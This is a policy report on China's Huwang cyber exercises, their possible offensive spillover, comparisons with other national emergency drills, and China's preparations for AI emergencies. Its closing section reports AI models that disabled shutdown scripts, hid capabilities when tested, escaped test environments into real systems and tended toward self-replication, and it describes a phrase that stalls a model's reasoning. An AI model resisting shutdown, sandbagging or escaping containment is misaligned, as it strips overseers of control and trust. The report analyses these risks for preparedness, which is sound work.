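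Switching off a useful service for the two weeks of an exercise would hide it from the attackers but teach its owner nothing about defending it. Permanently disconnecting a forgotten server, however, does improve security. Referees could distinguish between the two by listing each operator's services beforehand, deducting points for any that disappear, and checking again a month later.

Hired staff make an operator look stronger than it is. If all 3,000 of QiAnXin's specialists worked for the usual two weeks in 2020, the company put about 42,000 person-days into a single exercise. Operators lose much of that skill when the specialists leave. The US Navy's results raise a similar doubt. Its ships reported more incidents in 2025, which DOT&E attributed to an embedded defence team and to instructions the team gave before each assessment. It is unclear whether the ships' crews would do as well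 without the team.

QiAnXin proposes replacing emergency security operations with permanent ones. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid have done this with their standing teams. A bank or city government with a smaller budget could instead run part of each exercise with only its own staff, then compare the result with its performance when it uses hired help.

Scoring causes problems whenever it rewards something other than good defence. A bonus for tracing attackers gives defenders a reason to chase an intruder they should be removing. If the target system is worth the most points, they may guard it closely and neglect the systems around it. QiAnXin complains of organisations that treat each symptom separately and block whichever hole the attackers used last. The reported 2021 change to reward detection and recovery is a sensible correction. Organisers could also award points for repairs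 that survive a later attack.

Secrecy is the cost with the strongest justification, and it may also be the hardest to reduce. A detailed account of how attackers entered a power company would help real attackers, and managers will be less frank if they expect newspapers to report their failures. But a hospital in one province can't learn from a breach at a hospital in another if it never hears of it. Closing meetings spread some lessons among the participants. Personal contacts may spread more. Cary and Benincasa (2024), in *Capture the (red) flag*, argue that hacking contests within a sector create friendships through which organisations such as hospitals can warn each other of similar threats. A yearly public summary would also reach people who were not invited, and QiAnXin's list of ten weaknesses shows that such a summary can avoid identifying the victims.

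### The argument that the exercises build attack capability

Foreign analysts worry that some of the attackers who learn to break into well-defended networks during the exercises may later do the same abroad for the Chinese state.

CSET found in 2022 that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built cyber ranges or were building them. It studied five with ties to the military or the security services, two of which let users practise on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power stations and pipelines. CSET expected the ranges to improve both China's defences and its attacks, and warned that foreign defenders might one day face attacks rehearsed on copies of their own networks. At the time, it saw no sign of a physically destructive or disruptive Chinese cyberattack on another country's critical infrastructure.

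*Simulation Meets Reality*, a 2025 conference talk by Danowski and Benincasa, identified 120 Chinese companies that provide attack-defence exercises or cyber ranges. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the United States indicted or sanctioned three firms that offer range services, i-SOON, Sichuan Silence and Integrity Tech, alleging that they had supported, or had links to, groups that attacked American government and infrastructure systems. Integrity Tech also helped to draft the education ministry's white paper, and CSET describes it as the leading builder of ranges for Chinese cities.

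Talbert extends the argument to the grid operators. Researchers at a China Southern subsidiary published a method in 2024 for generating attacks on Modbus, a protocol common in American and European power grids. Other researchers with ties to the two companies have studied blackouts in Britain, California and the European Union. In September 2024 China Southern exhibited its own range for rehearsing attacks on a grid. Talbert adds that China's policy of military-civil fusion lets the state call on state-owned companies for military purposes and concludes that the armed forces would probably draw on these teams in a conflict.

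In 2018 the CAC and the MPS issued a notice requiring contestants to disclose the software flaws they found to the police and "other relevant departments". It also told hackers to apply to the MPS before travelling to contests abroad. Cary and Benincasa say that regulations in 2021 extended compulsory collection to industry, whereas Talbert says that researchers must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days and may not disclose it to foreigners. On either account the state learns of many flaws early. Besides CNVD, China has a national database run by a body under the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Talbert says that this body rewards contributors with prizes and preferential government contracts.

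In 2018, after China stopped its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests, the Tianfu Cup opened in Chengdu as a domestic replacement. *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (Uren, 2024) summarises research by Benincasa reporting that a method of breaking into iPhones demonstrated by a contestant at the event was later used in attacks on Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. Employees of i-SOON also believed that security agencies passed flaws from the contest to their contractors.

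### How far the evidence goes

The Tianfu Cup case is the strongest link between a Chinese hacking event and a real operation, but the event was not a Huwang exercise. Contestants competed to break widely used products, and an iPhone flaw can be exploited in any country. Huwang attackers break into particular Chinese organisations, so much of what they find, such as a weak password at a gas company or a forgotten server in a ministry, is useless against targets abroad.

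If an attacker in an exercise finds an unknown flaw in a Chinese bank's foreign firewall, every other office that uses the same firewall has that flaw too. The police would then know of a flaw that is valuable to an intelligence service, but the public evidence does not show whether they pass such flaws on. Of the 2,097 flaws in security products that CNVD had published since 2010, QiAnXin counted 1,459 in foreign products, though not all of these came from exercises.

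The three named companies show that a firm can provide ranges and also face accusations of helping hackers, but they don't show how common this is. If all three are among the 120 providers, they make up 2.5 per cent of the total. The true share could be higher, because the United States can accuse only the firms it has found out about. The firms may also have taken on both kinds of work because they employed good hackers, in which case the exercises were a sideline and did not produce the skill. Being on a list of participants is not evidence that a provider took part in hacking abroad.

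Some of Talbert's evidence would also look much the same if the programme were purely defensive, though this does not rule out an offensive purpose. Manufacturers all over the world use Modbus, so a Chinese grid company has good reason to test it, and the title of the 2024 study describes the work as detecting vulnerabilities. Grid engineers everywhere study other countries' blackouts. Talbert also points to a Chinese standard for ranges that relies on MITRE ATT&CK, an American catalogue of attackers' methods, but QiAnXin uses the same catalogue in a product for detecting intruders.

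The skills do carry over to attack, and the best evidence is American. DOT&E's cyber programme openly assesses attack capabilities as well as defences. In 2016 it reported that realistic tests of the military's own attack tools had revealed serious problems that laboratory tests had missed, which developers could then correct. If realistic practice improves American attacks, it presumably improves Chinese ones. The United States began work on a national cyber range in 2008, two years before China's first, and Cary and Benincasa trace many of China's cybersecurity education efforts to an American programme.

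China differs more in what the state can demand afterwards. Uren describes China's system as more deliberately built than the American one, which grew without central direction. Because reporting is compulsory, the state can use a researcher's discovery without the researcher's cooperation. Not everyone would cooperate. The well-known hacker Qidan He, for example, lost a job at the online retailer Pinduoduo after refusing to take part in activity He considered unlawful.

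Ending the Huwang exercise would probably do little to weaken Chinese hacking abroad. Cary and Benincasa count 54 annual hacking contests in China, one of which, the MPS's own Wangding Cup, has drawn more than 35,000 participants in a single year. These contests would continue, and the ranges and reporting rules would remain. Huwang adds legal practice against alert defenders on working networks, which is hard to get anywhere else and probably makes good attackers somewhat better. The defenders get the same practice, and Chinese hospitals and power companies would lose it if the exercise stopped.

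The MPS could reduce the suspicion with little harm to defence. It could require attackers to report every product flaw to the manufacturer as soon as they report it to the police, set a deadline for the repair, and publish the number of flaws reported and repaired each year. Foreign governments would still have to trust that the ministry kept nothing back, and they may distrust Chinese AI drills for the same reason. But a flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once customers have installed the repair, so prompt reporting would protect both Chinese and foreign operators.

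## What do other national emergency drills rehearse?

When attackers in a Huwang exercise gain control of the computers that run a city's gas supply, they save a screenshot, the referees award the points, and the gas keeps flowing. In a real attack, most of the work would come after the attackers gained control. Someone would have to decide whether to shut off the gas, and the police, the energy regulator and the city government might each expect one of the others to decide. Residents would need a warning they could believe. If attackers hit several cities at once, officials would have to choose which one got the few engineers who knew the equipment. Hospitals would have to keep running without gas. Restoring the supply could also take far longer than restoring the computers, because workers may have to check the appliances in every home before turning the gas back on.

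Huwang rehearses little of this, mainly because its safety rules forbid attackers from disrupting the business that runs on a network, so nobody has to cope with a disruption. Disaster, nuclear and health authorities assume the disruption has already happened and rehearse how governments respond.

### The duty to hold drills

China's Emergency Response Law covers prevention, warning, rescue and recovery for natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. The legislature revised it on 28 June 2024, with effect from 1 November. The revision was slow, with earlier drafts dating from December 2021 and December 2023, which Wei (2024) presents alongside the final text in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*.

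The law requires county and township governments to hold "necessary" drills, which leaves local officials to decide how often to practise and how hard to make the drills. Companies, public institutions and residents' committees must hold their own when the local government asks. Authorities must revise their emergency plans when a drill exposes a problem.

More specific duties come from rules on emergency plans that the State Council's general office issued in January 2024 to replace a set from 2013. Plans for a particular kind of emergency, and those of individual government departments, need a drill at least every three years. After each drill, organisers must assess whether the plan was practical and whether the commanders coordinated well, and the rules encourage them to hire outside evaluators. According to an official of the Ministry of Emergency Management, work on the new rules began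 in 2021, three years after a reorganisation created the ministry and gave it the job of coordinating emergency plans.

The same system covers cyberattacks. The National Overall Emergency Plan of February 2025 classes cybersecurity and data security incidents as accidents, alongside mine disasters, transport crashes and nuclear accidents. In principle, a large cyberattack should therefore involve the emergency authorities as well as the police and the internet regulator, but a Huwang exercise gives them little chance to practise working together.

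### Emergency Mission 2025

The Ministry of Emergency Management's main national drill series, Emergency Mission, has rehearsed earthquakes and floods in earlier editions. The 2025 edition took place on 24 June in several provinces at once, including at Dongning in Heilongjiang and Puyang in Henan, according to Lu (2025), a reporter for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The scenario was an extreme disaster that causes "three cuts", the simultaneous loss of roads, electricity and communications. Each failure makes the others harder to deal with. Officials in the disaster area can't report what they need, and repair crews can't drive in to restore communications.

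One of the exercise's four parts was a large forest fire. HeliOps (2025), a helicopter trade magazine carrying the manufacturer's account, lists an AG600 amphibious aircraft, an MA60 firefighting aircraft and a Wing Loong-2H drone among the equipment. The drone can carry a mobile phone base station to give a cut-off town a signal before anyone reaches it by road.

Fang Yudong, deputy director of the ministry's big data centre, said afterwards that teams had restored the roads, communications and electricity. He said the exercise had tested new equipment and tactics, and that the ability to handle the loss of all three was now "initially formed". The manufacturer reported that its aircraft had completed every mission. These accounts come from an organiser and a supplier, and neither gives the details an outsider would need to judge the results, such as how many hours a town spent without a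 signal or which town had to wait while another got the drone.

The scenario is still good, and cyber exercises could borrow it. QiAnXin advises defenders to run their whole response through a single command platform, and Macau's 2020 command exercise relied on an incident-notification platform. Both depend on the platform surviving. A serious attacker might well attack it first, and responders who had practised the three cuts would at least have thought about how to pass on orders without it.

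### Nuclear, radiation and epidemic drills

Nuclear authorities hold security exercises to rehearse the response to people who want to steal material or sabotage a plant. They hold separate emergency exercises to rehearse the response to a release of radiation, whatever its cause.

China's Storm-2025 was a security exercise at the Fuqing nuclear power base in Fujian, where China's first home-designed Hualong One reactor began commercial operation in 2021. Xinhua's *China conducts nuclear security drill in eastern province* (2025) reports that the China Atomic Energy Authority organised it with the MPS and several other departments. The environment ministry also took part. The authority called the exercise successful but gave few details, understandably for a drill on defending a reactor. The choice of organisers matters most here because the police ministry that runs Huwang has already run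 an exercise with a technical regulator that knows far more about the hazard than the police do.

The best recent example of an emergency exercise is ConvEx-3, an international nuclear drill that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds every three to five years. The 2025 exercise simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant on 24 and 25 June. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The scenario ran for 36 hours without a break, so teams had to hand over to a second shift in the middle of a crisis. Many Chinese cyber exercises run only during office hours and so don't test this handover.

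China's part in ConvEx-3, an international nuclear emergency exercise held in 2025, was mainly medical. A centre at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) joined at the request of the national nuclear emergency office and a World Health Organization network, according to China CDC's *"ConvEx-3 (2025)" International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded* (2025). Chinese agencies can evidently rehearse a foreign accident with foreign governments. They had a clear reason to do so, since a radioactive cloud crosses borders and treaties dating from 1986 already specify whom a country should notify.

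Provinces also need to practice coordinating with each other. In 2025 Tianjin's environment bureau simulated a radiation accident and brought in its counterparts from Beijing and Hebei. China Environment Network's *Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei provinces conduct first radiation safety collaborative management drill* (2025) describes it as the first such joint drill in the region. It is a little surprising that they had not held one before, since the region is crowded and has many hospitals and factories that use radioactive sources.

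In an epidemic, unlike many other emergencies, nobody can be sure at first that there is an emergency. Laboratories have to recognise a dangerous new virus among thousands of ordinary samples. On 5 September 2025, the Chinese National Influenza Center held a scenario exercise in Beijing for members of its national laboratory network. China CDC's *Scenario Exercise for the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response Plan Project* (2025) places it within a World Health Organization project on stockpiling and upgrading laboratory technology. It was a specialist exercise and did not rehearse a whole pandemic, in which the hardest decisions are who gets hospital beds and vaccines and when to close schools. Laboratory staff don't make those decisions.

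Cyber defenders often face the same problem as the laboratories, because an unusual login may come from an intruder or from an employee on holiday. Huwang only partly tests their judgement, since defenders know that attackers are coming and roughly when.

### Drills in which everyone knows the answer

Most of these official accounts report success, probably in part because organisers planned for it. *应急演练设计与推演*, a Tsinghua University Press textbook on designing drills, assigns writing the plan, script and handbook to one group and running the event to another. It suggests drawing the second group from the first, because people who helped write the script know the sequence and can help the drill go smoothly and achieve its expected effect.

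Organisers need a script of some kind. Without one, two teams might close the same road, or an observer might mistake a simulated explosion for a real one. But if participants also have the script, they can prepare for events that would otherwise surprise them. If they know that a pump will fail at ten o'clock, they will have a lorry with a spare waiting nearby. The audience then sees a fast repair but does not learn how long it would take to find a spare pump at night.

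A flood drill in Weifang, a city in Shandong province, shows how this can creep in. The city's flood headquarters held it in 2024 to find weak points in its flood response. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Reflection on Comprehensive Exercise of Flood and Typhoon Prevention*, describe five set tasks:

- a tabletop exercise on managing water along the Bailang river
- stopping a leak under a dyke
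- supplying emergency power and light
- raising a dyke
- rescuing people from the water

The organisers based the scenario on a real flood from 2019, which made it realistic, but the officials involved already knew how that flood had developed and which decisions had worked. The evaluators concluded that the drill "fully demonstrated" every stage of the response and met its expected goals. They named no weak points in their summary, although finding them was the purpose. All five evaluators worked for the centre that runs the Bailang river reservoir, so they were not outsiders.

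A State Council guide from 2009 distinguishes drills that test a plan from demonstration drills, which follow the plan closely for the benefit of observers. A demonstration can teach newcomers what a good response looks like, but it is misleading when officials count it as evidence that they are ready.

Chinese authorities have tried several remedies, including surprise drills. Emergency officials call a drill "double-blind" when participants know neither its time nor its content beforehand. The Ministry of Transport's 2019 rules for urban railways encouraged similar drills, with no notice of the time, place or content. The ministry issued a revised version in July 2024. The rules cover collisions, derailments, equipment failures and sudden crowds, and cities that share a line must coordinate their drills. The 2019 rules did not require surprise drills, though, and a manager who expects senior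 visitors has good reason to prefer a rehearsed one.

Another remedy is to have an outside body set the standard for success. In December 2025, the emergency ministry assessed an earthquake rescue team at a training base in Beijing against the standards of INSARAG, a United Nations-backed network of search and rescue teams. According to China Daily, China became the tenth country whose national accreditation process the network recognises. A fixed international standard makes it harder for organisers to change the goal to fit the result. But recognition also allows China to assess its own teams, so the ministry still judges people it is responsible for.

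Huwang compares well with these drills because its defenders don't know what route the attackers will take. Competent attackers also earn points for beating them, so no script can guarantee a good result. Disaster drills have no real equivalent of an opponent deliberately looking for weaknesses. The nearest would be a separate group of experts who choose the worst moment for a pump to fail and tell nobody.

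### Cyber Storm: the response without the hacking

The United States runs a national cyber exercise that covers much of what Huwang leaves out and stays off working networks. Congress requires the series, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*, and the exercise normally takes place every two years. Players receive injects, such as a report of stolen data or a simulated news story, and respond from their normal places of work. A control team in Arlington, Virginia, directs the scenario.

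Cyber Storm IX ran for three days in April 2024, with more than 2,200 participants from over 100 companies, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states (some only observing) and 11 partner countries. In the scenario, described in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), attackers used badly configured cloud services to break into food and farming companies. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* reports that food deliveries to shops slowed, grocers' payment systems failed, and news reports of delays and errors confused the public. The players included customer-care staff, lawyers, press officers and senior managers. A simulated social media site let them see how the public was reacting to what they said.

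The published findings are much more candid than anything from the Chinese drills. Many companies were surprised by how little their cloud provider could see of what happened inside their own part of the cloud. Companies that reported an incident to the government received no follow-up and didn't know what officials would do with the information. A state government might have to report the same attack separately to the Treasury, the health department and others, depending on which of its agencies the attackers hit. Most of the federal departments responsible for particular sectors had neither the knowledge nor the staff to coordinate a technical response.

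Officials also disagreed about how bad the attack was. CISA and its partner agencies rated it "High", the orange level on the federal scale. A group under the National Security Council thought an incident of this size should realistically be rated "Severe", or red. Some important agencies gave no rating because they couldn't spare the staff. China could face the same dispute, since its law sorts natural disasters, accidents and health emergencies into four grades. A drill can test whether ministries would agree on the grade.

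The National Security Council group recommended setting up a special body to coordinate the whole federal response, but the three-day exercise ended before players could see that body at work. The exercise showed that companies didn't know whom to call, but it was too short to show whether the government could manage the crisis once everyone had called.

The findings rest on observers' notes, questionnaires and discussions, which are good at revealing confusion but can't show that a different response would have worked. CISA also has an interest in some of the conclusions. Participants wanted a single place to report attacks, and the agency's report records their view that CISA was the logical choice. They may well be right, but an agency that wanted the role would also have a reason to publish that view.

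Publishing lessons doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. The federal government has no formal system for tracking lessons across its national exercises, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by Legis1 (2026), a website that covers Congress. Several agencies also run their own national drills without coordinating. CISA planned the next Cyber Storm for autumn 2026, with about 2,000 infrastructure owners and operators. A simple test of the series would be whether companies that report an attack during that exercise get an answer.

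### Locked Shields: hackers and decision-makers together

NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), in Estonia, runs Locked Shields, a yearly exercise that combines live attacks with decisions for lawyers, press officers and political leaders. It takes place on a cyber range, so attackers can do things that would be too dangerous to try on a working power grid.

The 2026 edition of Locked Shields involved more than 4,000 people from 41 countries in 16 multinational teams, most of them connecting from home. Each team played a rapid reaction force sent to help Berylia, a fictional ally. Over two days, they defended simulated power grids, 5G networks, satellites and military systems against about 8,000 attacks, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). For the first time, they had to protect an election system.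 Teams also handled problems in international law, public communication, forensic investigation and national decision-making.

These tasks have been part of the exercise for years. In 2017, teams defending a fictional air base also had to answer legal and media injects, as Security Affairs' *NATO Locked Shields 2017, world’s largest cyber defence exercise just ended* (2017) reports. About a fifth of the 2019 participants represented strategic decision-makers, according to Janes (2019). In that year's scenario, attacks during and after an election cut power, damaged water purification, and made the public doubt the election result, which led to unrest. Decision-makers were needed because technicians can repair a water plant, but persuading people that the count was honest is a job for the government.

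AI has already changed cyber attack and defence. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a CCDCOE representative who named large language models as the year's newest lesson and called them a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders. The representative said the models had not existed in their current form even a year earlier. An exercise designed around the attackers of two years ago would therefore be too easy.

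Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, and his colleague Brita Achberger argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises* that the main weakness of these exercises is their short length. They seldom last more than a few days, whereas a real intruder may install hidden access and wait many months before using it. Much state activity online consists of long campaigns that never cause a dramatic failure. Officials who have practised only with short, destructive attacks may come to expect those and overlook the slow ones.

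Cooperation is hard to measure as well. Early editions of Locked Shields gave teams extra points for helping one another, but the organisers struggled to score this meaningfully or reconcile it with competition. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) announced a new scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience. It may work better, but a team that can win still has a reason to keep its best people on its own network.

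Smeets and Achberger also object to the idea of winning. Locked Shields ends on schedule and ranks its teams. In 2026 Latvia and Singapore's joint team came first, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. Real defenders never reach a final score, and a government whose team did well might think it is safer than it is. Huwang's rankings and trophies carry the same risk.

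It is uncertain how much participants learn. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis that measured learning at Locked Shields and a related exercise, notes that many people regard such exercises as the best training available, although the evidence is often anecdotal. Smeets and Achberger point out that a cyber range makes better evidence possible because organisers can record what each team does and study it afterwards, which is far harder in a flooded city.

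### How the drills compare

In the table below, "surprise" means how much participants know in advance, and some of those entries are judgements based on the organisers' descriptions. The drills that put senior officials under pressure never use a working network. Huwang uses one and gives its defenders a real opponent, but it mostly tests technicians and their managers. Locked Shields comes closest to doing both, but it uses an imaginary country.

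| Exercise | System touched | Decision-makers tested | Surprise | Published lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huwang | Working networks | Operators' technical staff and managers | Medium: dates roughly known, attack route unknown | None in detail from the police; some from vendors |
| Emergency Mission 2025 | Real rescue equipment, simulated disaster | Emergency officials and rescue teams | Low: four set parts | An official's favourable verdict |
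| Storm-2025 (nuclear security) | A real nuclear site, simulated threat | Several ministries | Not public | Organisers called it successful |
| ConvEx-3, 2025 (nuclear accident) | Real communication channels, simulated accident | National authorities and international bodies | Not public | General news release |
| Influenza exercise, 2025 | None known | Laboratory specialists | Not public | General news release |
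| Weifang flood drill, 2024 | Real flood equipment, simulated flood | City flood headquarters | Low: five set tasks and a familiar flood | Evaluation by local staff, favourable |
| Cyber Storm IX, 2024 | No working networks | Companies, states and federal agencies, including senior leaders | Medium: dates known, injects arrive during play | Eight detailed findings, many critical |
| Locked Shields 2026 | Cyber range | Technical teams, lawyers, press officers and national decision-makers | Medium: dates and setting known, live attackers | Rankings and general remarks |

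## How far has China prepared for AI emergencies?

China's leaders have called for an AI emergency response system, regulators have told AI companies how to handle incidents, and government institutes test models for dangerous behaviour. The published plans are much more detailed for companies than for the government.

### Calls for an emergency system

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI emergency preparedness reached China's top leaders. In September 2024 an international group of AI experts urged governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". The well-known Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan signed the statement. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, so the idea had a supporter close to policymakers.

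That December TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published a draft emergency guide for AI services. The committee accepted comments from 18 to 31 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*.

At an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. In a later white paper on national security, the State Council promised a "rapid, effective response" to security problems from new technologies such as AI. TC260 had published its draft four months before the Politburo met, so Xi was partly endorsing work that had already begun.

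Legislators have done less. An article they added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. But AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the social enterprise Concordia AI, points out that the article creates no new duties for AI developers. The law still requires drills mainly from operators of critical infrastructure, whether or not they use AI.

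### AI in the national emergency plan

The Party and the State Council issued the National Overall Emergency Plan in February 2025 to replace a plan from 2005. AI security appears once in the new plan, in a list of things that local governments and departments should monitor for early signs of an emergency. The same list includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, food safety, plant pests and unusual movements in finance.

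The listing shows that officials think AI could cause an emergency of some kind. Zhang and colleagues also take it as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That evidence is weak, because AI is one item on a list that also covers plant pests.

The plan's separate list of emergency types does not include AI. Officials would therefore have to treat an AI incident as another type, most likely a cybersecurity, data security or information security incident. The internet regulator, the CAC, coordinates the response to these. If someone used AI to help make and release a virus, officials would presumably treat the result as an epidemic and a crime, and they might give the AI model little attention at first.

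The omission also affects drills. Any department that leads the drafting of an emergency plan must schedule and hold regular drills, and officials who neglect this can face discipline. A national plan for AI emergencies would create that duty, but an instruction to monitor AI does not.

Two of the plan's general rules would suit AI emergencies well. Officials must quickly raise the level of response to extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. They must also immediately report any incident that could become a major one, whatever its current grade. A serious AI incident might well start small, with an AI agent behaving oddly on one company's servers before anyone is harmed.

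### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework lists risks and recommends countermeasures, and the changes between versions show how official concerns have grown.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework concentrated on flaws in AI systems and risks from their use. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

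Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version focuses much more on agents and has an appendix on managing their risks.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) briefly describes models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. It cites industry reports that some models, when ordered to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were in a test and hid their capabilities. Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable.

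The committee also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could decide to attack other computers, causing sudden, widespread cyber incidents. In the preface, it asks whether self-improving AI might develop faster than people can predict or control.

The opening principles of version 3.0 call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Companies should improve their emergency procedures so that they can find a problem, locate its source and deal with it, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state media outlet 央广网. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, says that "emergency" testing should run through the whole process. Li was explaining how to evaluate AI systems,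 so this probably means extra tests at short notice, though it could include drills.

The framework is voluntary, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

### The emergency guide for AI services

TC260's emergency guide is more practical. It applies to generative AI services, which produce text, images or other content. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the guide to 15 September 2025, and TC260 released it a week later.

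The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Zhang and colleagues trace the ten to a 2023 national standard, GB/T 20986. Using the standard's categories lets an AI company and a bank describe an attack to regulators in the same terms, but they predate the wide use of AI agents.

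Concordia AI's summary covers three kinds of incident, presumably the ones most relevant to AI:

- Content security incidents involve harmful or illegal output, such as a model explaining how to hack a computer or steal data.
- Data security incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of data.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with the model itself and flooding a service with requests until it fails.

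Companies grade an incident's severity on four levels, based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1, "especially major", would include AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Level 2, "major", would include a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Levels 3 and 4 cover less serious incidents.

Grading an incident by the damage already done works for a data leak, where the damage is a fair guide to the urgency, but less well for an incident that is dangerous because of what might happen next. If a company's AI agent copied itself to a rented server abroad, the company might have lost no money and nobody would yet have been hurt, so it could reasonably choose a low level. The national plan's rule on reporting incidents that could grow would help, provided the company's staff recognised the danger.

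**The four phases.** The guide follows the four phases of the Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Suppose a medical chatbot starts showing patients other people's records. Under the guide, the company would go through roughly these steps:

1. Before anything goes wrong, it sets up an incident response team and decides when staff should escalate a problem. It trains them, holds drills and keeps its collection of test questions up to date.
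2. It monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the traffic on its systems. An automatic alert shows that the chatbot is printing identity numbers.
3. The team classifies and grades the incident, activates the response plan and informs the regulators. It suspends the chatbot and, if necessary, retrains the model.
4. Afterwards the company investigates the causes, shares what it has learned and updates its manuals and training.

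The guide places drills in its first phase and is written for service providers, so the companies hold the drills themselves. Concordia AI's summary mentions no frequency or scenario for them. Unless regulators ask for more, a company could probably meet the recommendation by discussing a data leak for an afternoon.

A company drilling alone would also miss the problems that arise between organisations. In Cyber Storm IX, companies discovered that their reports got no follow-up, and they could discover this only because government agencies were taking part. A Chinese AI company that practises filing a report without a regulator taking part will not learn whether anyone would act on it.

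The guide barely covers the most serious risks. Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, but none to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control. If a model gave someone instructions for making a biological weapon, the company would probably treat it as a content security incident and suspend the service or retrain the model. Those steps would stop the model from repeating the instructions but would not help find the person who already had them.

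Suspending a service also works only if the company controls every copy of the model, which it doesn't for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 of its framework that users can remove an open-source model's safeguards and that nobody can repair all the copies at once. This is a large gap in China's preparations because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

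Concordia AI expects the guide to build skills that could later help with more serious risks. That seems right for basics such as having a response team and knowing who is allowed to switch off a service, because a company would need those in any emergency.

### Why testing a model is not rehearsing a response

Chinese institutes have tested AI models for several years. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. For the 2026 round, companies register their models, and CAICT evaluates them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

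In July 2025 CAICT reported on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu that can write code. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code. CAICT reported most of its results without naming the models, so a business using one of the 15 might not know whether it had chosen a high-risk one. Huwang's secrecy has the same drawback.

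The national response team, CNCERT, announced its own AI cybersecurity testing initiative on 18 May 2026. The CAC and other agencies are guiding it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). CNCERT is a good choice to run the tests because it also issues threat warnings and could turn the flaws it finds into drill scenarios.

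These tests measure what a model does, while a drill measures what people do when a model causes trouble, so a good result in one is little evidence of a good result in the other. A flaw described in ChinAI illustrates the difference. Researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could send DeepSeek's R1 model into a chain of reasoning it could not stop. A tester who discovers such a flaw reports it, and the developer tries to fix it.

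Suppose attackers send the phrase thousands of times on a Monday morning to a hospital that uses the model to sort patients' messages. The staff would have to notice that the servers were overloaded and work out that the cause was an attack, not a busy morning. Somebody would need the authority to switch the system off. Nurses would then have to sort the messages by hand, including the ones stuck in the queue. A test of the model covers none of this, so its result doesn't show how well the hospital would cope.

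In a study of loss of control, the Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 models into simulated situations in which they might try to copy themselves, for example when their computing resources were cut. According to AI Safety in China, more than half showed a tendency towards what the researchers called "uncontrolled self-replication". The results are a useful warning about the models, but the study didn't test whether a cloud company would notice an unauthorised copy or know whom to call.

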